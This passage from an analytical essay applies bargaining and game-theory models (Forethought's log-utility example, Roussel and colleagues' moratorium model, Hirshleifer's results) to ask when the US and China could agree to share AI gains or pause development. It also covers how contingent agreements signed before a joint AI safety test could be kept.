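Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and China. In its example, the winner of the AI race ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Each country's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what it has, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. If a country has a probability p of winning, it values the race as much as a guaranteed amount of:

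V = 10^(4p)

At even odds this comes to 100 units. An even split would give each country 5,000, fifty times as much, so both should prefer it. As the odds move in one side's favour, that side demands more.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the other side accepts | Left over to bargain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
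| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Forethought calculates that both countries would accept an even split as long as neither has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning. A leader with a 95 percent chance refuses an even split, but it would still gain from an uneven one. If it took 8,000 units and left 2,000, both countries would be much better off than if they raced.

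The example also shows why both countries would prefer to make a deal before learning the odds. If they start at even odds and wait for a test that will show one of them to have a 95 percent chance, they then split equally whatever is left to bargain over, so the leader gets about 8,150 units and the other gets 1,850. Before the test, neither knows which one will lead, and each values that prospect at about 3,880 units. Signing before the test would have given them 5,000 each.

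These numbers depend on how strongly governments dislike risk. If satisfaction rose with the square root of resources instead of the logarithm, the race at even odds would be worth 2,550 units to each country, and the leading country would refuse an even split once its chance of winning passed 70 percent. A government that valued every unit equally would have almost no reason to share. Nobody has measured governments' attitudes to gambles of this size, and leaders who think their country deserves to win may be much more willing to take them.

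Forethought also assumes that the two countries agree on the odds. Not knowing who would win helps rivals reach a deal when they recognize their uncertainty, but not when both are sure of winning. If each country thought it had a 95 percent chance, together they would demand 12,620 units when there are only 10,000 to share. A test that showed the odds to be even would then make a deal possible.

### Which answers help and which do not

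Rivals can't choose the answer to an experiment, but they can work out in advance how each possible answer would affect them.

| Shared answer | Effect on a race without a treaty | Effect on the chance of a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a danger to everyone | Safer, if the danger is large enough | Higher |
| The first to succeed wins a large prize | More dangerous | Lower for a pause, but sharing the prize becomes more valuable |
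| Progress will be slow | Safer | Unclear: more time to agree, but less urgency |
| One side is certain to win | Usually safer | Lower for sharing, except on the leader's terms |

Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium gives rough numbers for some of these effects. Suppose two evenly matched states are in a race where the loser gets nothing. By their formulas, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause if the harm from losing control of AI would be at least 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. But a state will pause while its rival races only if the harm would be at least 8.9 times that value.

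Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to pause only if the other does, which Roussel and colleagues call a trust game. A joint experiment could help most in this range, because each government would know that the other had seen the same result, though it might still doubt whether the other would act on it.

A larger prize for the winner makes a pause harder to keep. If both states expected the loser to get 30 percent of the value of winning, and an experiment then showed that the loser would get nothing, the danger needed to sustain a mutual pause would double from 0.8 to 1.6. Greater confidence that superintelligence is possible also makes a pause harder to keep, because both states become surer that racing is worthwhile.

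A large prize strengthens the case for a binding agreement to share it, even though it makes an unenforced pause more fragile. In Forethought's example, the even split is so attractive because losing the race would be terrible. Stafford and Trager's pacts to share knowledge also became possible only when losing was bad enough.

News that progress will be slow should make a race safer. States that expect slow and uncertain progress probably expect a small lead to matter little. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies are more willing to hold back when safety research moves quickly compared with AI. Slow progress also gives governments time to build the inspection systems a treaty would need. But governments may decide a treaty can wait, and lose the chance to sign while the odds are still roughly even.

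If one side is certain to win, the two kinds of agreement fail for different reasons. Suppose the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model has an 88 percent chance of winning when both states choose the same policy. It has no reason to break a mutual pause, because it would probably win anyway and racing would only add danger. The laggard will break the pause unless the harm from losing control is at least 3.6, because racing is its best chance of catching up. In Forethought's example, the agreement fails because the leader no longer wants to share equally.

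The leader wants safety and the laggard wants a share, so the leader could offer a modest share in return for a pause. At 95 percent, an offer of 1,000 units would give up a tenth of the prize and be worth hundreds of times more to the laggard than racing. But the laggard would have to believe it will receive them.

### Signing before the test

The parties sign a contingent agreement before a test, and its terms depend on the result, as in the earlier deal to adopt limits only if a test showed AI to be uncontrollable. They therefore bargain before they learn the outcome, which is the order that Hirshleifer's result favours. They would also need a term for an unclear result, such as repeating the test once and treating a second unclear result as a failure.

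Disagreement can make such an agreement easier to sign. Hirshleifer gives the example of a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 by betting on his own horse won't pay for the race alone, but several owners will share the cost, since each thinks his horse is the fastest. Similarly, a government that is sure AI is safe expects the test to spare it from limits, while a worried government expects it to lead to them, so both may sign even though at least one will be disappointed.

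The disappointed party might then break the agreement. How serious this problem is depends on whether the result also changes what that party wants. In the earlier example, one government put the risk that AI is uncontrollable at 30 percent and the other put it at 2 percent. Each would lose 100 points by racing if AI is uncontrollable and gain 20 if it is safe. If a perfect test showed that AI is uncontrollable, the more confident government would not want to break the limits, because racing would lose it 100 points.

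An imperfect test is less convincing. If the test is right 90 percent of the time, an alarming result raises the confident government's estimate from 2 percent to about 15.5 percent. That is just below the one in six at which limits become worthwhile, so the government would still gain 1.4 points by breaking its promise. It would also foresee this and refuse to sign.

The worried government could solve both problems by promising to give the confident government 2 points, but only if the result is alarming and the confident government keeps to the limits. A test that was right 95 percent of the time would also work, because an alarming result would then raise the confident government's estimate to 28 percent, and it would want the limits in its own interest.

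Agreements to share the prize are harder to keep, because a result that raises one side's odds of winning lowers the other's. Suppose the two countries in Forethought's example agree on an even split, and a test then indicates that one of them has a 95 percent chance of winning. Racing is now worth 6,310 units to the leader and the agreement is worth 5,000, so the leader has a reason to leave the agreement.

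The two countries could allow for this when they sign, for example by agreeing to give 6,400 units to whichever country the test favours and 3,600 to the other. Before the test, each country would value this deal at 4,800 units, nearly as much as a certain 5,000 and much more than the 3,880 it could expect by waiting. After the test, the leader would keep its promise, because it would value racing at less than 6,400.

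But the countries will keep learning after the test. When the leader's chance reaches 99 percent, racing is worth 9,120 units to it, so it has a reason to violate even this agreement. If it eventually becomes strong enough to take everything, sanctions and a damaged reputation won't stop it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats this as a signalling problem, in which a state knows whether it would exploit a decisive advantage but its rival does not. No experiment on AI can show whether a state would do this, because that depends on the government that controls the AI.

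Forethought suggests several ways to make the stronger side keep its word. The two countries could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by cheating once, though this fails if one of them can build a decisive technology in secret. They could also jointly build a military force run by AI systems that enforce the agreement. That would require AI systems both countries knew they could control, and they may be running the experiment because they don't know how to build such systems.

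A more modest option is to give the agreement an expiry date. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth. A fixed term limits what each side can lose by signing, but it can encourage the parties to race for a stronger position before they renegotiate. This danger is smaller with the short pauses described earlier, which would each cover only one training run.
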